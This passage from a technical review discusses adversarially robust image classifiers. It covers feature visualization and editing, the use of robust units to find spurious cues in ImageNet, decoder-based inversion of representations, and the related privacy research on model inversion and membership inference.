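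Standard networks visualized with regularizers are a tougher comparison. Engstrom and colleagues reprinted pictures that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made of units in the last layer of GoogLeNet, using their Fourier parameterization and other aids. The pictures are attractive, but the three wrote that these neurons "do not seem to correspond to particularly meaningful semantic ideas". Engstrom and colleagues also visualized the first four units of VGG16's representation with random jitter and rotation. These images were clearer than the unregularized ones but much harder to recognize than those from the robust network.

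This suggests that adversarial training changes the units themselves and doesn't just make the search easier. A regularizer can remove noise from the picture of a unit, but if the unit responds to a jumble of unrelated things, the picture will still be jumbled. The comparison is loose, though, because the regularized pictures come from GoogLeNet and VGG16 and the robust ones from a ResNet-50. Most of the robust pictures also come from the network trained on nine groups of animals, which might have more units available for features like legs or stripes. The results on the full ImageNet were similar, so the small number of classes probably doesn't explain the gap in quality, but the difference in architecture still could. The researchers also judged that gap themselves.

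### Adding a feature to a photograph

If the seed is a photograph and the search stops early, the result is the same photograph with something added. Engstrom and colleagues call this feature manipulation. They stop at the first step $t$ at which the chosen unit $i$ exceeds every other unit:

$$R(x_t)_i > \max_{j \neq i} R(x_t)_j$$

Maximizing one unit without a regularizer added stripes to the objects in randomly chosen photographs, and maximizing another added red limbs. The researchers named these units "stripes" and "red limbs" after seeing the resulting images. They repeated the procedure with many random photographs and random units.

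The stopping rule adapts to each photograph, so nobody has to choose a number of steps by hand. Engstrom and colleagues describe it as a heuristic. Because units differ in their usual range of activation, a unit whose activation is usually high will satisfy the rule after a slight change, while one whose activation is usually low may need a change large enough to damage the photograph. The rule also depends on the network being robust. On a standard network, the chosen unit could overtake all the others while the photograph still looked the same, which would be an adversarial example rather than an edit.

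Image generators could already make edits of this kind, and other systems could turn horses into zebras, but those systems need a dataset and a trained model for each kind of change. Each unit of a robust classifier provides a possible edit without further training, but the edits are limited to the features the units have learned.

### Other data and architectures

Boychev (2023), in *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, repeated the experiment on a small scale. He trained a standard and a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and a standard and a robust ResNet-50 on 150 ImageNet classes at 128 by 128 pixels, keeping the conditions the same within each pair. The perturbation radius was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for ImageNet, smaller than in the MIT experiments. Maximizing one unit of the robust CIFAR-10 network for 400 steps produced frog features, and the test images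 that most activated that unit were all frogs. The same procedure on one unit of the robust ImageNet network produced a texture typical of starfish, and its most activating test images were all starfish. The standard networks produced no comparable features.

Boychev's result agrees with the original, but he shows only a few units, and these correspond to whole classes. A classifier has to distinguish frogs from other things, so a frog unit is less surprising than a stripe unit, since stripes appear in many classes. Maximizing a class score instead of a unit also gives recognizable images on robust networks, and Boychev found that these images, as a set, were statistically closer to real photographs than those from a standard network.

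The evidence for vision transformers is less direct. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) examines attention maps in two transformer designs, DeiT-S and XCiT, after adversarial training in which each pixel value could change by up to 4/255. Attention maps show how strongly the network draws on each part of an image. In the standard DeiT-S, most of the maps were sparse and similar to one another, while in the robust version, different maps highlighted different parts and objects. However, these maps don't show what an image that maximizes a single unit would look like. Croce and colleagues' inversions of a robust DINO model show that gradient search can produce recognizable images on a transformer, but those inversions matched a whole embedding, not one unit.

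### Using robust units to find spurious cues

Researchers have used these pictures most extensively to find spurious cues, which are things that often appear with an object but are not part of it, such as a feeder in photographs of hummingbirds. A classifier that learns the cue can score well on a benchmark and then fail on photographs where the cue or the object appears without the other. Finding such cues used to require people to guess what they might be and then label thousands of images. A robust network provides 2,048 candidate features, and the pictures help people work out what each one is.

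Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) set up the basic procedure in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*. They presented each unit of a robust ResNet-50, trained at radius 3, using the photographs that activate it most, a heatmap for each photograph, and a "feature attack". The heatmap enlarges the unit's 7 by 7 grid of activations to the size of the image. The feature attack runs Engstrom's maximization for 500 steps, starting from those same photographs. The attack helps when the heatmap is ambiguous. For one unit, the heatmaps highlighted a monkey's body, tail and face in different photographs, while the attack amplified limbs and tails.

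They then used the robust units to describe the errors of a standard ResNet-50. For each class, they picked the 20 units whose activations carried the most information about whether the standard network was right. They fed these activations to a decision tree, which splits the photographs by whether a unit's activation is above or below a threshold. For example, the standard network mislabelled 31% of the training photographs of purses. Among those in which one robust unit was weak, the error rate was 42%, which implies about 21% among the rest. The pictures suggested that this unit responds to buckles. A second unit appeared to respond to dog collars. When the standard network labelled a photograph "Rhodesian ridgeback", it was wrong 32% of the time if this second unit was weak and about 16% of the time otherwise.

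A buckle is a real part of many purses, so Singla and colleagues call it an overemphasized feature rather than a spurious one. A person has to make this distinction because the tree cannot. About five crowd workers described each of 1,200 such visualizations. For more than 800, their average ratings for ease and confidence were both above 3. When asked which view helped most, workers chose the heatmaps in 43% of answers, the feature attacks in 18% and both in 32%.

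An analysis of errors misses cues that help the network. If every photograph of a class contains the cue, the network may label them all correctly, and there are no errors to explain. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, therefore ranked units by how much they contribute to a class score. The importance of unit $j$ for class $i$ is its weight times its average activation over the images that the robust network assigns to that class:

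$$I_{ij} = w_{ij} \cdot \overline{R_j}$$

Five crowd workers judged each of 1,160 pairs of a class and a unit, made up of the top five units for each of 232 classes. They looked at photographs, heatmaps and feature attacks for each pair and decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. A pair counted as spurious if most workers chose a separate object or the background. This happened for 160 pairs, spread over 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious.

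The workers had judged each unit from just five photographs. Singla and Feizi therefore took the 65 photographs of the class that most activated each spurious unit, and asked new workers whether the heatmaps for the top and bottom photographs in that set highlighted the same thing. Most workers said yes for 152 of the 160 units. The heatmaps could then serve as rough outlines of the cue in thousands of photographs that nobody had labelled by hand.

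*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes. Of the 5,000 class-unit pairs, 630 were spurious, and these were spread over 357 classes. The same unit can be spurious for one class and legitimate for another. For example, a unit that probably responds to mountains was spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but legitimate for "volcano" and "valley".

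### From single units to directions

With 2,048 units for 1,000 classes, many units have to serve several classes, and a cue may be spread over more than one unit. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for combinations of units instead. For class $k$, they multiplied each activation by its weight, which gives a vector of contributions $\psi_k(x)$ that add up to the class score, apart from a constant. They then applied principal component analysis to the training photographs of that class. This finds the perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ along which the contributions vary most from photograph to photograph. The contribution of direction $l$ to the class score is

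$$\alpha_l(x) = (\mathbf{1} \cdot v_l)\,\big((\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k) \cdot v_l\big)$$

where $\bar\psi_k$ is the class average and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The class score is the sum of all the $\alpha_l$ plus a constant, so the method splits the score exactly into parts.

They visualized a direction by maximizing $\alpha_l$ for 200 steps from a plain grey image. They limited the total change to 30, because maximizing single units with a large limit tends to drive the activation far too high. They started from grey because the feature attack starts from photographs that already contain the cue and may only exaggerate it. A feeder that appears on a grey background must come from the network. If the image contains no bird but the network still gives "hummingbird" a high probability, the cue alone is enough for that prediction.

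Neuhaus and colleagues made such pictures for the 128 directions with the most variance in each class and kept the ten that the network assigned to the class with the most confidence. A machine learning researcher went through all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, and marked a direction as spurious only if its picture mainly showed something outside the class, the five top training photographs all contained that thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly off the class object. A second person checked the 337 candidates and removed those they disagreed with, which left 322 in 233 classes.

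These criteria are stricter than Singla and Feizi's, so the total is lower. Yet the directions also revealed cues that the single units had missed. For example, a feeder is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs. In Singla and Feizi's robust network, the top five units for the class responded to similar groups of photographs, and none revealed the feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues later chose 100 classes for a test set, including 46 for which the earlier work had reported no spurious cue.

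### Does a standard network use the same cues?

All these cues come from robust networks, which few people deploy because they are less accurate. The method is useful only if the standard network relies on the same cues.

The decision trees show at most a correlation. Singla and colleagues say that the robust units may describe the data rather than anything inside the network under study. Purses with visible buckles may also be the ones photographed from close up, and those photos could be easier to recognize for reasons other than the buckles.

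Singla and Feizi added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the image region that a heatmap marked, reasoning that noise does no harm in regions the network doesn't use. A standard ResNet-50 correctly labelled 95.4% of photographs of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any region of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious unit, noise on at least one spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some region of the object.

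This tests the standard network directly but imprecisely. The heatmaps have soft edges and can overlap the object, and noise adds something to an image as well as hiding what was there. Singla and Feizi got similar results after matching the overall amount of noise, so differences in that amount don't explain the effect. But the count of 34 classes comes from comparing the most favourable pairs of regions. Averaged over all classes, noise on spurious regions and noise on objects did about equal damage to four standard networks. Neuhaus and colleagues add that a network can use a cue as supporting evidence, as people do, without being misled by it. In their view, a cue is harmful only if it triggers the label when the object is absent.

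They tested for this with real photographs by ranking the nine million pictures in OpenImages by $\alpha_l$ and looking for ones that contained the cue but not the object. Three standard networks (a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B) all labelled some photographs of feeders without birds "hummingbird". The networks gave this label even to some pictures of bees on a feeder, although ImageNet has a class for bees. The networks also labelled graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus plants "koala".

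These examples show that the failure occurs but not how often, because the researchers kept only pictures that fooled all the networks. For a broader comparison, they built a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. They included a photograph only if two people agreed that it showed the cue without the object and at least two of the four networks (the robust one and the three standard ones) gave it the wrong label. The score is the probability that a network rates a photograph of the object above a cue-only photograph, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

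| Network | Training data | Mean score on Spurious ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used to find the cues | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| Singla and Feizi's robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.651 |
| Standard ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 0.748 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.851 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | ImageNet | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | a larger version of ImageNet, then ImageNet | 0.917 |

A standard ResNet-50 ranks a cue without the object above the real object about 15% of the time. The cues also affect standard networks, including transformers, but less than they affect robust ones. Part of the difference arises because the first robust network's own directions were used to select the test photographs. But Singla and Feizi's robust network was not used in the selection and scored almost as badly. Robust networks are also less accurate, so they give real objects lower probabilities,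 which lowers their scores too. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi found a similar pattern when they used noise to measure how much more each of 42 networks depends on the object than on its surroundings. On their scale, where a higher score means more dependence on the object, adversarial training lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38.

Neuhaus and colleagues also modified the standard networks. For each cue, they found the direction in the standard network's representation that varied most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the training photographs of the class, then removed any positive contribution from that direction to the class score. This raised the standard ResNet-50's score from 0.851 to 0.860 and the ResNet-101's from 0.748 to 0.795, with no loss of accuracy. These gains suggest that the directions are related to the cues. The robust network gained much more, from 0.630 to 0.763.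 The smaller gains in standard networks may mean that they rely less on these cues, or that the matching direction captures only part of how they encode them.

None of these tests can find cues that a standard network uses and a robust one does not. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on faint pixel patterns, so such a cue would probably not show up in the robust units. Singla and Feizi also note that their method may miss cues that have no location in the image, such as a person's gender or race, because neither a heatmap nor a feature attack can show them.

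## Does a robust representation hold more of the image, or is it only easier to search?

Gradient descent recovers an image from a robust network's representation but not from a standard network's. One possible reason is that the robust representation contains more of the image. Another is that both contain about the same amount, but only the robust network's gradients lead the search to the image. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, raised this question about Engstrom's results and noted that both explanations could be true.

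A learned decoder helps to separate the two explanations because it turns a representation into an image without any search. If it is trained without the classifier's gradients, poor gradients cannot make its reconstructions worse. If it still reconstructs images better from a robust network, the gradients cannot be the whole explanation.

If a decoder recovers a detail that it could not have guessed, the representation must contain that detail. A failure is less conclusive, because the detail may be missing or stored in a form that this decoder cannot decode.

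### A decoder for class scores

Teterwak and colleagues inverted the logits, the 1,000 class scores that an ImageNet classifier computes before converting them into probabilities. The logits are a linear readout of the penultimate layer, so any detail they contain is also in that layer. But a standard network's penultimate layer could contain details that the logits lose, since the readout in a ResNet-152 reduces 2,048 activations to 1,000 scores.

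The images are only 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 values across three color channels. That is about 12 values per logit, compared with 73.5 per activation in Engstrom's ImageNet inversions, so the decoder has much less to fill in.

The decoder is a version of BigGAN, a generative adversarial network that normally generates an image of a given class. Teterwak and colleagues replaced the class label with the whole logit vector $z$. At each normalization layer, the generator standardizes each channel's activations, then scales and shifts them by amounts that small networks compute from $z$. The generator also receives 120 random numbers, so it can generate many different images for the same logits.

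A second network, the discriminator, scores an image $x$ together with a logit vector:

$$D(x,z) = (w_1 + W_2 z) \cdot \Psi(x)$$

Here $\Psi(x)$ is a list of features that the discriminator computes from the image. The $w_1$ term scores how natural the image looks, and the $W_2 z$ term scores how well it fits the logits. Training raises the score for real photographs paired with their own logits and lowers it for generated images, while the generator learns to make images that score highly. The loss never compares pixels. The classifier only supplies logits for real photographs, and no gradient passes through it.

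The researchers trained a separate decoder for each of three classifiers: a standard ResNet-152, a robust ResNet-152 and a standard Inception-V3. They tested the decoders on photographs that neither the classifiers nor the decoders had been trained on.

### Robust and standard logits compared

All three decoders recovered much of the colour, texture and background of the originals. They often lost the left-right orientation and the exact positions and number of objects, such as how many hockey players were in a scene. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that orientation and position may disappear because classifiers commonly train on randomly flipped and cropped photographs.

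Standard logits therefore also hold a great deal of the image, and the networks differ only in degree. Earlier work had suggested that standard logits held less. When Dosovitskiy and Brox decoded a standard network's logits in 2016, a viewer could identify the object in only about half of their eleven published examples. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that the logits did contain the details, but the older decoder was too weak to recover them.

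Four people looked at 64 photographs, each with reconstructions from two networks, and chose the reconstruction closer to the original. They chose the robust ResNet's over the standard ResNet's 76.5% of the time. Because all four judged the same images, their 256 answers are not independent, but even if only the 64 images count, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the preference is clear. They had no clear preference between the standard ResNet and Inception, which split 52.7% to 47.3%. LPIPS scores, where lower is better, show the same pattern, with 0.314 for the robust ResNet, 0.376 for the standard one and 0.388 for Inception.

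The choice of decoder mattered at least as much as the choice of network. Teterwak and colleagues also retrained Dosovitskiy and Brox's older decoder on the robust network's logits, and people preferred images from their own new decoder 87.5% of the time. The older decoder scored slightly better on LPIPS, at 0.309 against 0.314. Teterwak and colleagues think this is because it was trained to minimize a loss very similar to LPIPS.

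They also held the logits fixed and changed the 120 random numbers. This mostly altered the pose, size and position of objects, and altered the images less for the robust network. The robust logits apparently leave fewer details to the generator.

In a related test, Teterwak and colleagues added random noise to the logits. Images reconstructed from the robust network's logits stayed similar enough that a viewer could still group those with the same original, while the content of images from the standard network changed much more. They explain this by saying that standard logits lie closer together. The average distance between a photograph's logits and the mean for its class was 42.33 for the standard network and 43.78 for the robust one. This 3% difference seems too small to account for the visible effect. Another possibility is that a standard network does record many details, but as differences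 between logits so small that a little noise wipes them out.

In another test, the researchers put 500 reconstructions back through the classifier. When the robust network had labelled the original correctly, it gave the reconstruction the same label 54% of the time, compared with 49.3% for the standard network. When the networks had mislabelled the original, the rates were 35% and 29.9%. With so few images, gaps of about five points could be due to chance.

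Reconstructions of misclassified photographs looked about as faithful as those of correctly classified ones. Teterwak and colleagues infer that such errors come from badly placed class boundaries rather than a failure to record what is in the picture.

### How the robust network was trained

Teterwak and colleagues describe their robust network as adversarially trained, but the source they cite for it is mainly about a different method. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, wanted to avoid the cost of running a long attack at every training step. They measured how far the loss $\ell$ around an image departs from a straight-line prediction:

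$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left| \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell(x) \right|$$

Their training adds this quantity to the ordinary loss, along with a penalty on the change in loss that the gradient predicts. If both are small, no change to the image within the radius can raise the loss much. Training still requires a search for the worst $\delta$, but the search needs only two steps at a radius of 4/255 on ImageNet.

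Qin's group trained ResNet-152 networks both ways at that radius. The network trained with the new method correctly labelled 72.7% of unaltered test images and 47.0% of attacked ones, compared with 69.2% and 39.7% for the adversarially trained network. Either kind would count as robust, but the comparison by Teterwak's group may not show the effect of Mądry's procedure specifically. Qin's group also used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, in their networks, so robustness may not be the only difference between the two ResNets that Teterwak's group compared.

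### The same comparison on other networks

Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, made a more closely matched comparison. They trained a standard and a robust AlexNet with the same learning-rate schedule, then trained identical decoders on the last convolutional layer of each. They kept the decoder simple, mirroring the classifier's architecture, so that any improvement would come from the representation.

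They used three combinations of a pixel loss, a feature loss and an adversarial loss. The pixel loss is the average absolute difference between the reconstruction and the original. The feature loss compares the classifier's activations on the two images. The adversarial loss comes from a discriminator, as in BigGAN. Because the feature loss sends gradients through the classifier, a decoder trained with it can benefit from the robust network's better gradients. Of the three combinations, only the pixel loss alone avoids this.

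The researchers repeated the experiment on a VGG-16 trained on 143 ImageNet classes and a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10. In each cell below, the first number is for the standard network and the second for the robust one.

| Classifier | Decoder losses | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | pixel | 17.56 / 19.90 | 0.454 / 0.505 | 0.624 / 0.596 |
| AlexNet | pixel, feature | 14.46 / 17.18 | 0.103 / 0.284 | 0.713 / 0.601 |
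| AlexNet | pixel, feature, adversarial | 15.06 / 17.23 | 0.307 / 0.358 | 0.547 / 0.567 |
| VGG-16 | pixel, feature | 18.35 / 21.06 | 0.466 / 0.538 | 0.327 / 0.225 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | pixel, feature | 17.38 / 22.14 | 0.590 / 0.810 | 0.255 / 0.232 |

The robust network has a higher PSNR in every row, by a little over 2 dB on AlexNet, 2.7 dB on VGG-16 and 4.8 dB on the WideResNet. A gain of 2.3 dB, as in the first row, means about 40% less squared error, and a gain of 4.8 dB means about two-thirds less. The first row matters most to this question, because the decoder had no access to the classifier's gradients and the robust network still did better on all three measures.

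The one exception is LPIPS in the third row, where the robust network does slightly worse. The gap of 0.02 is small compared with the spread between images, about 0.055. Still, for AlexNet, whether robust representations give perceptually closer reconstructions depends on how the decoder was trained.

The WideResNet result also shows that the standard network's much worse reconstructions are not due to a lack of room in the representation. At this layer, the decoder reads 40,960 activations per image, more than enough to store the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. The standard network's earlier layers have either discarded details or encoded them in a way that the mirror-image decoder cannot undo.

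### Does a larger training radius help?

If robustness makes representations easier to decode, more robustness might make them easier still. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues trained AlexNet at four attack radii, then trained a decoder for each version on part of ImageNet. Their main text divides the radii by 255, but the appendix gives the main AlexNet's radius as 3, with attack steps of length 0.5. Steps that long would make little sense within a radius of 3/255, so the radii are probably on the same scale as Engstrom's 3.0.

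| Training radius | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 53.69 | 13.12 | 0.20 | 0.657 |
| 0.5 | 49.90 | 14.41 | 0.26 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 43.80 | 15.50 | 0.30 | 0.614 |
| 3 | 39.83 | 15.53 | 0.26 | 0.629 |
| 4 | 36.31 | 15.61 | 0.25 | 0.644 |

SSIM and LPIPS are best at a radius of 2 and then get worse. PSNR keeps rising, but by only 0.11 dB between radii of 2 and 4. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 shows a similar pattern. Its PSNR rises from 14.73 dB with standard training to 18.52 dB at a radius of 0.5. It peaks at 19.63 dB at a radius of 1.5 and is 19.44 dB at 3.5. SSIM and LPIPS are best at a radius of 1.

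Most of the benefit on the ResNet-18 thus comes from a small amount of robust training, which lowers accuracy by less than seven points. The later decline would make sense if a larger radius makes the network discard any detail faint enough for the attacker to change. Fine texture would disappear first, and SSIM and LPIPS are sensitive to texture, while PSNR depends more on large areas of colour and penalizes blur too little. The experiment does not test this explanation directly, but it would mean that adversarial training makes some of the image easier to recover and removes some of the rest from the representation.

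### Learned decoders against gradient search

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues also measured how well Engstrom's gradient-based inversion, which its inventors had judged by eye, works on the last convolutional layer of their robust AlexNet. For comparison, they included a decoder by Dosovitskiy and Brox that has 12.7 million weights, while their own has 4.7 million.

| Method | Classifier | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
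|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | robust AlexNet | 16.72 | 0.181 | 0.630 |
| Mirror-image decoder | robust AlexNet | 17.23 | 0.358 | 0.567 |
| Mirror-image decoder | standard AlexNet | 15.06 | 0.307 | 0.547 |
| Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder | standard CaffeNet | 15.32 | 0.417 | 0.531 |

On the robust AlexNet, the decoder beats gradient search on all three measures. Even on the standard AlexNet, the same decoder beats gradient search on the robust one in SSIM and LPIPS, though not in PSNR. The larger decoder, also on a standard network, has the best SSIM and LPIPS.

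A standard network's representation can therefore yield a recognizable image, even though gradient search almost entirely fails to recover one. Much of the contrast in Engstrom's pictures must come from the search. Robust networks keep a smaller advantage when a decoder replaces the search, so easier searching does not explain the whole contrast. But that advantage depends on the particular decoder, and a stronger one might narrow it, so it does not establish that the robust representation contains more information in the information-theoretic sense.

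### How much does the decoder fill in?

Like any learned image prior, a decoder trained on photographs fills in whatever the representation doesn't specify. Teterwak's decoder is trained with a discriminator to produce natural-looking images, and a BigGAN given only the class can already generate a convincing dog. A convincing dog in the reconstruction is therefore no evidence that the logits contain more than the class. Evidence of that would be correctly reconstructed details that the class doesn't determine, such as the colour of the dog's coat and what is behind it.

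Realistic reconstructions can be misleading. Teterwak and colleagues found that reconstructions from Inception often looked more like photographs than those from the standard ResNet but were less true to the original. In one, a red T-shirt turned purple and its design changed.

Rojas-Gomez's experiment shows the same trade-off. For the robust AlexNet, adding the feature and adversarial losses to the pixel loss made the images perceptually closer to the originals (LPIPS fell from 0.596 to 0.567) but made their pixel values less accurate (PSNR fell from 19.90 to 17.23 dB). A decoder trained only on pixel differences tends to produce plainer images that are easier to trust, because wrongly guessing sharp detail increases its loss more than blurring does.

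The decoder's prior cannot easily explain the difference between robust and standard networks, since both get the same kind of decoder trained on the same photographs. The prior could still hide part of the difference by making poor reconstructions look plausible. Testing on images unlike the decoder's training data is a useful check, because the prior helps less with those images.

Teterwak and colleagues took decoders trained only on ImageNet and gave them logits for small photographs from CIFAR-100, handwritten digits from MNIST and pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. Reconstructions from the robust network's logits were substantially better than those from the standard network's. No ImageNet class is a handwritten digit, so the shape of a recovered digit has to come mostly from the logits. However, the comparison rests on sample pictures, and it doesn't show why the standard network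 did worse. That network may have lost the digit's shape, or its logits may have been so unlike those of ordinary photographs that its decoder could not reconstruct the digit from them.

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues found a similar difference when they enlarged test photographs without retraining anything. At the normal size, the standard AlexNet's reconstructions scored 15.06 dB and the robust one's 17.23 dB. At ten times the width and height, the standard score fell to 13.10 dB and the robust score rose to 23.96 dB. Only the robust network's reconstructions improved, although the task should become easier for both networks because an enlarged photograph is smooth and each activation covers a smaller part of the scene.

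Reconstruction from robust networks also has limits. When Teterwak and colleagues rotated photographs by 90 degrees, the decoder for the robust network recovered textures such as brushwood fairly well but badly distorted the animals, which are nearly always upright in ImageNet. The researchers could not tell whether the classifier or the decoder caused the distortion.

### What inversion means for privacy

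Some systems store or transmit representations in place of photographs. Anyone who obtains one, along with the network that produced it or a suitable decoder, may be able to rebuild the picture. These experiments used test images, so the risk does not depend on a network having memorized the photographs. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues point out that robust networks increase this risk. But using a standard network offers little protection, because its representations can be decoded too.

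Recovering training data from a network's weights differs from inverting a representation because the attacker has no representation of the target image and must work from the network alone. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, argued that adversarial training makes this recovery easier. They attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers: a standard VGG16, a standard WideResNet and a robust WideResNet trained against changes of up to 10 in each pixel value on the 0–255 scale.

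The simplest attack is feature visualization applied to a class score, such as "bird", starting from a plain grey image. The standard WideResNet classified the image as a bird within 3 steps, long before it looked like one. The robust WideResNet took 1,136 steps, and its final image was much more recognizable. A second attack worked from coarse to fine resolution, which improved the images from the standard networks but hardly changed those from the robust one. A third attack used a generative adversarial network, but on the standard networks its images mostly reflected the photographs used to train the generator.

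A recovered image can show a recognizable bird without reproducing a training photograph. To measure leakage, Mejia and colleagues used the attacked network's features to find the training photograph most similar to each recovered image, then measured the pixel distance between the two. The average distance was 82.4 for the robust network, 97.1 for the standard WideResNet and 132.5 for VGG16. This is weak evidence of leakage, because the search used different features for each network and because a smooth, typical bird will be closer to most bird photographs than an image full of sharp repeated patterns. A convincing test would also show that the recovered images are closer to training photographs than to similar photographs the network never trained on.

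The reconstructed pictures suggest that the attack recovered features common to a class. Planes had blue skies and boats had water, while dogs, whose backgrounds vary, had only a contrasting colour behind them. Logos on planes appeared as blurred lines. Mejia and colleagues conclude that such attacks can reconstruct training images, but say that better measures are needed to tell whether an attack has recovered a specific training image or only trends in the dataset.

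This distinction is less reassuring for face recognition, because each class is one person and a typical image of the class shows that person's face. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) studies attacks on such networks. The attacks search for an input to a face generator that produces an image the network confidently assigns to the target person. The paper measures the leak by how often a separate classifier correctly identifies the person in the recovered image.

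Torp and colleagues looked at 18 networks, some undefended and others trained with published defences against these attacks. The networks that leaked less were also easier to fool with tiny adversarial changes. A regression based on accuracy under attack, along with ordinary accuracy, explained about 93% of the variation in leakage. To test whether this was cause and effect, they reversed adversarial training:

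$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \min_{\delta} L(\theta,x+\delta,y') \right], \qquad y' \neq y$$

The first term is ordinary training. For the second, the program finds a tiny change $\delta$ that makes the network identify the face as the wrong person $y'$, then trains the network to give that wrong answer. This rewards the network for relying on patterns people can't see. The researchers trained ten ResNet-152 networks and randomly assigned half of them to this method. The attack's success rate fell from 84% to 6.5%. In their main comparison, accuracy on unaltered faces was only slightly lower, at 93.9% against 95.8% for an undefended network. But changing each pixel value by at most 0.00001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut accuracy to 11.9%.

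This is strong evidence that making a network less robust protects against this attack. It does not directly show that adversarially trained networks leak more than ordinary ones, because none of the 18 networks was robust in the usual sense. At the common test radius of 8/255, all of them mislabelled almost every attacked image.

Another of Torp's experiments shows how much of a recovered face can come from the generator. The researchers deleted about 98% of the pixels in every training photograph before training a ResNet-152. The attack still produced an identifiable face 59% of the time, compared with 63% for a network of similar accuracy trained on whole photographs. The network never received the deleted pixels, so its weights could not have stored them. The generator filled them in, guided by the few that remained.

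In membership inference, an attacker tries only to determine whether a particular photograph was in the training set. Networks are usually more confident on images they were trained on, especially if they have overfitted, and the attacker can exploit this. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six robust training methods and found that all six made networks more vulnerable to this attack. Overfitting is a plausible cause. Mejia's robust WideResNet correctly classified 99.7% of its training images and 78.5% of new ones, a gap of 21 points, compared with 11 points for the standard version.

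Later work found no fixed relationship between robustness and privacy risk. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved for a simple kind of data that adversarial training can raise or lower the risk, depending on the radius and the number of training examples. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) compared several adversarial training methods on three datasets and found that the more robust networks did not always leak more. With a single method, however, a larger radius could increase the risk for individual images, including a picture of a raccoon that the networks had barely memorized.

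## Why does robust training change what gradient descent finds?

Adversarial training is meant only to make predictions stable, but it also changes the images that a gradient search finds. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which all start from the idea that standard networks respond strongly to patterns people can't see. They differ on where those responses come from and what robust training does to them.

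### Sharing what people ignore

Engstrom and colleagues compare adversarial training with convolutional layers, a much older way to build an invariance into a network. Convolutional layers treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the image. Adversarial training teaches the network to give the same answer across a set of changes that the designer chooses. If people also ignore those changes, the network shares an invariance with human vision. The network can no longer rely on features that the changes could erase, so it has to use others, which people are more likely to use too.

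The argument suggests which way robust training should change the features, but not how it does so. An invariance rules out some features but doesn't determine which of the rest the network learns. The set of changes allowed in training also leaves out many that people ignore. For example, raising every pixel value of an ImageNet picture by 0.02 is a change of length 7.8, well outside the training radius of 3.0, and hardly anyone would notice it. A shared invariance within the training radius also doesn't explain why the effects of the training reach far beyond it.

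### A linear example

A classifier with only two weights makes the mechanism easier to see. Suppose each image has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, and the classifier answers with the sign of $w \cdot x$. For an image labelled +1, the margin is $w \cdot x$, which is positive when the answer is right. An $\ell_2$ adversary may add any change $\delta$ of length up to $\varepsilon$. The most harmful choice points directly against $w$, so the margin becomes

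$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} w \cdot (x+\delta) = w \cdot x - \varepsilon \|w\|_2$$

The adversary's effect depends only on the length of $w$. A classifier with large weights loses more.

Suppose we describe each image with two numbers, the strength of a visible pattern and the strength of an imperceptible one. These strengths average 1 and 0.1 in images labelled +1, and −1 and −0.1 in images labelled −1. The table compares two choices of weights.

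| | Weights (1, 10) | Weights (1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| Length of $w$ | 10.05 | 1.005 |
| Average margin against an adversary with $\varepsilon = 0.15$ | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Length of the smallest change that raises the output by 1 | 0.0995 | 0.995 |
| Imperceptible share of that change's squared length | 99% | 1% |

Without an adversary, the weights (1, 10) give about twice the margin of the weights (1, 0.1). An adversary with a radius of 0.15 reduces the margin by 1.51 for (1, 10) but by only 0.15 for (1, 0.1), which leaves (1, 0.1) with the larger margin. The two margins are equal at a radius of about 0.11.

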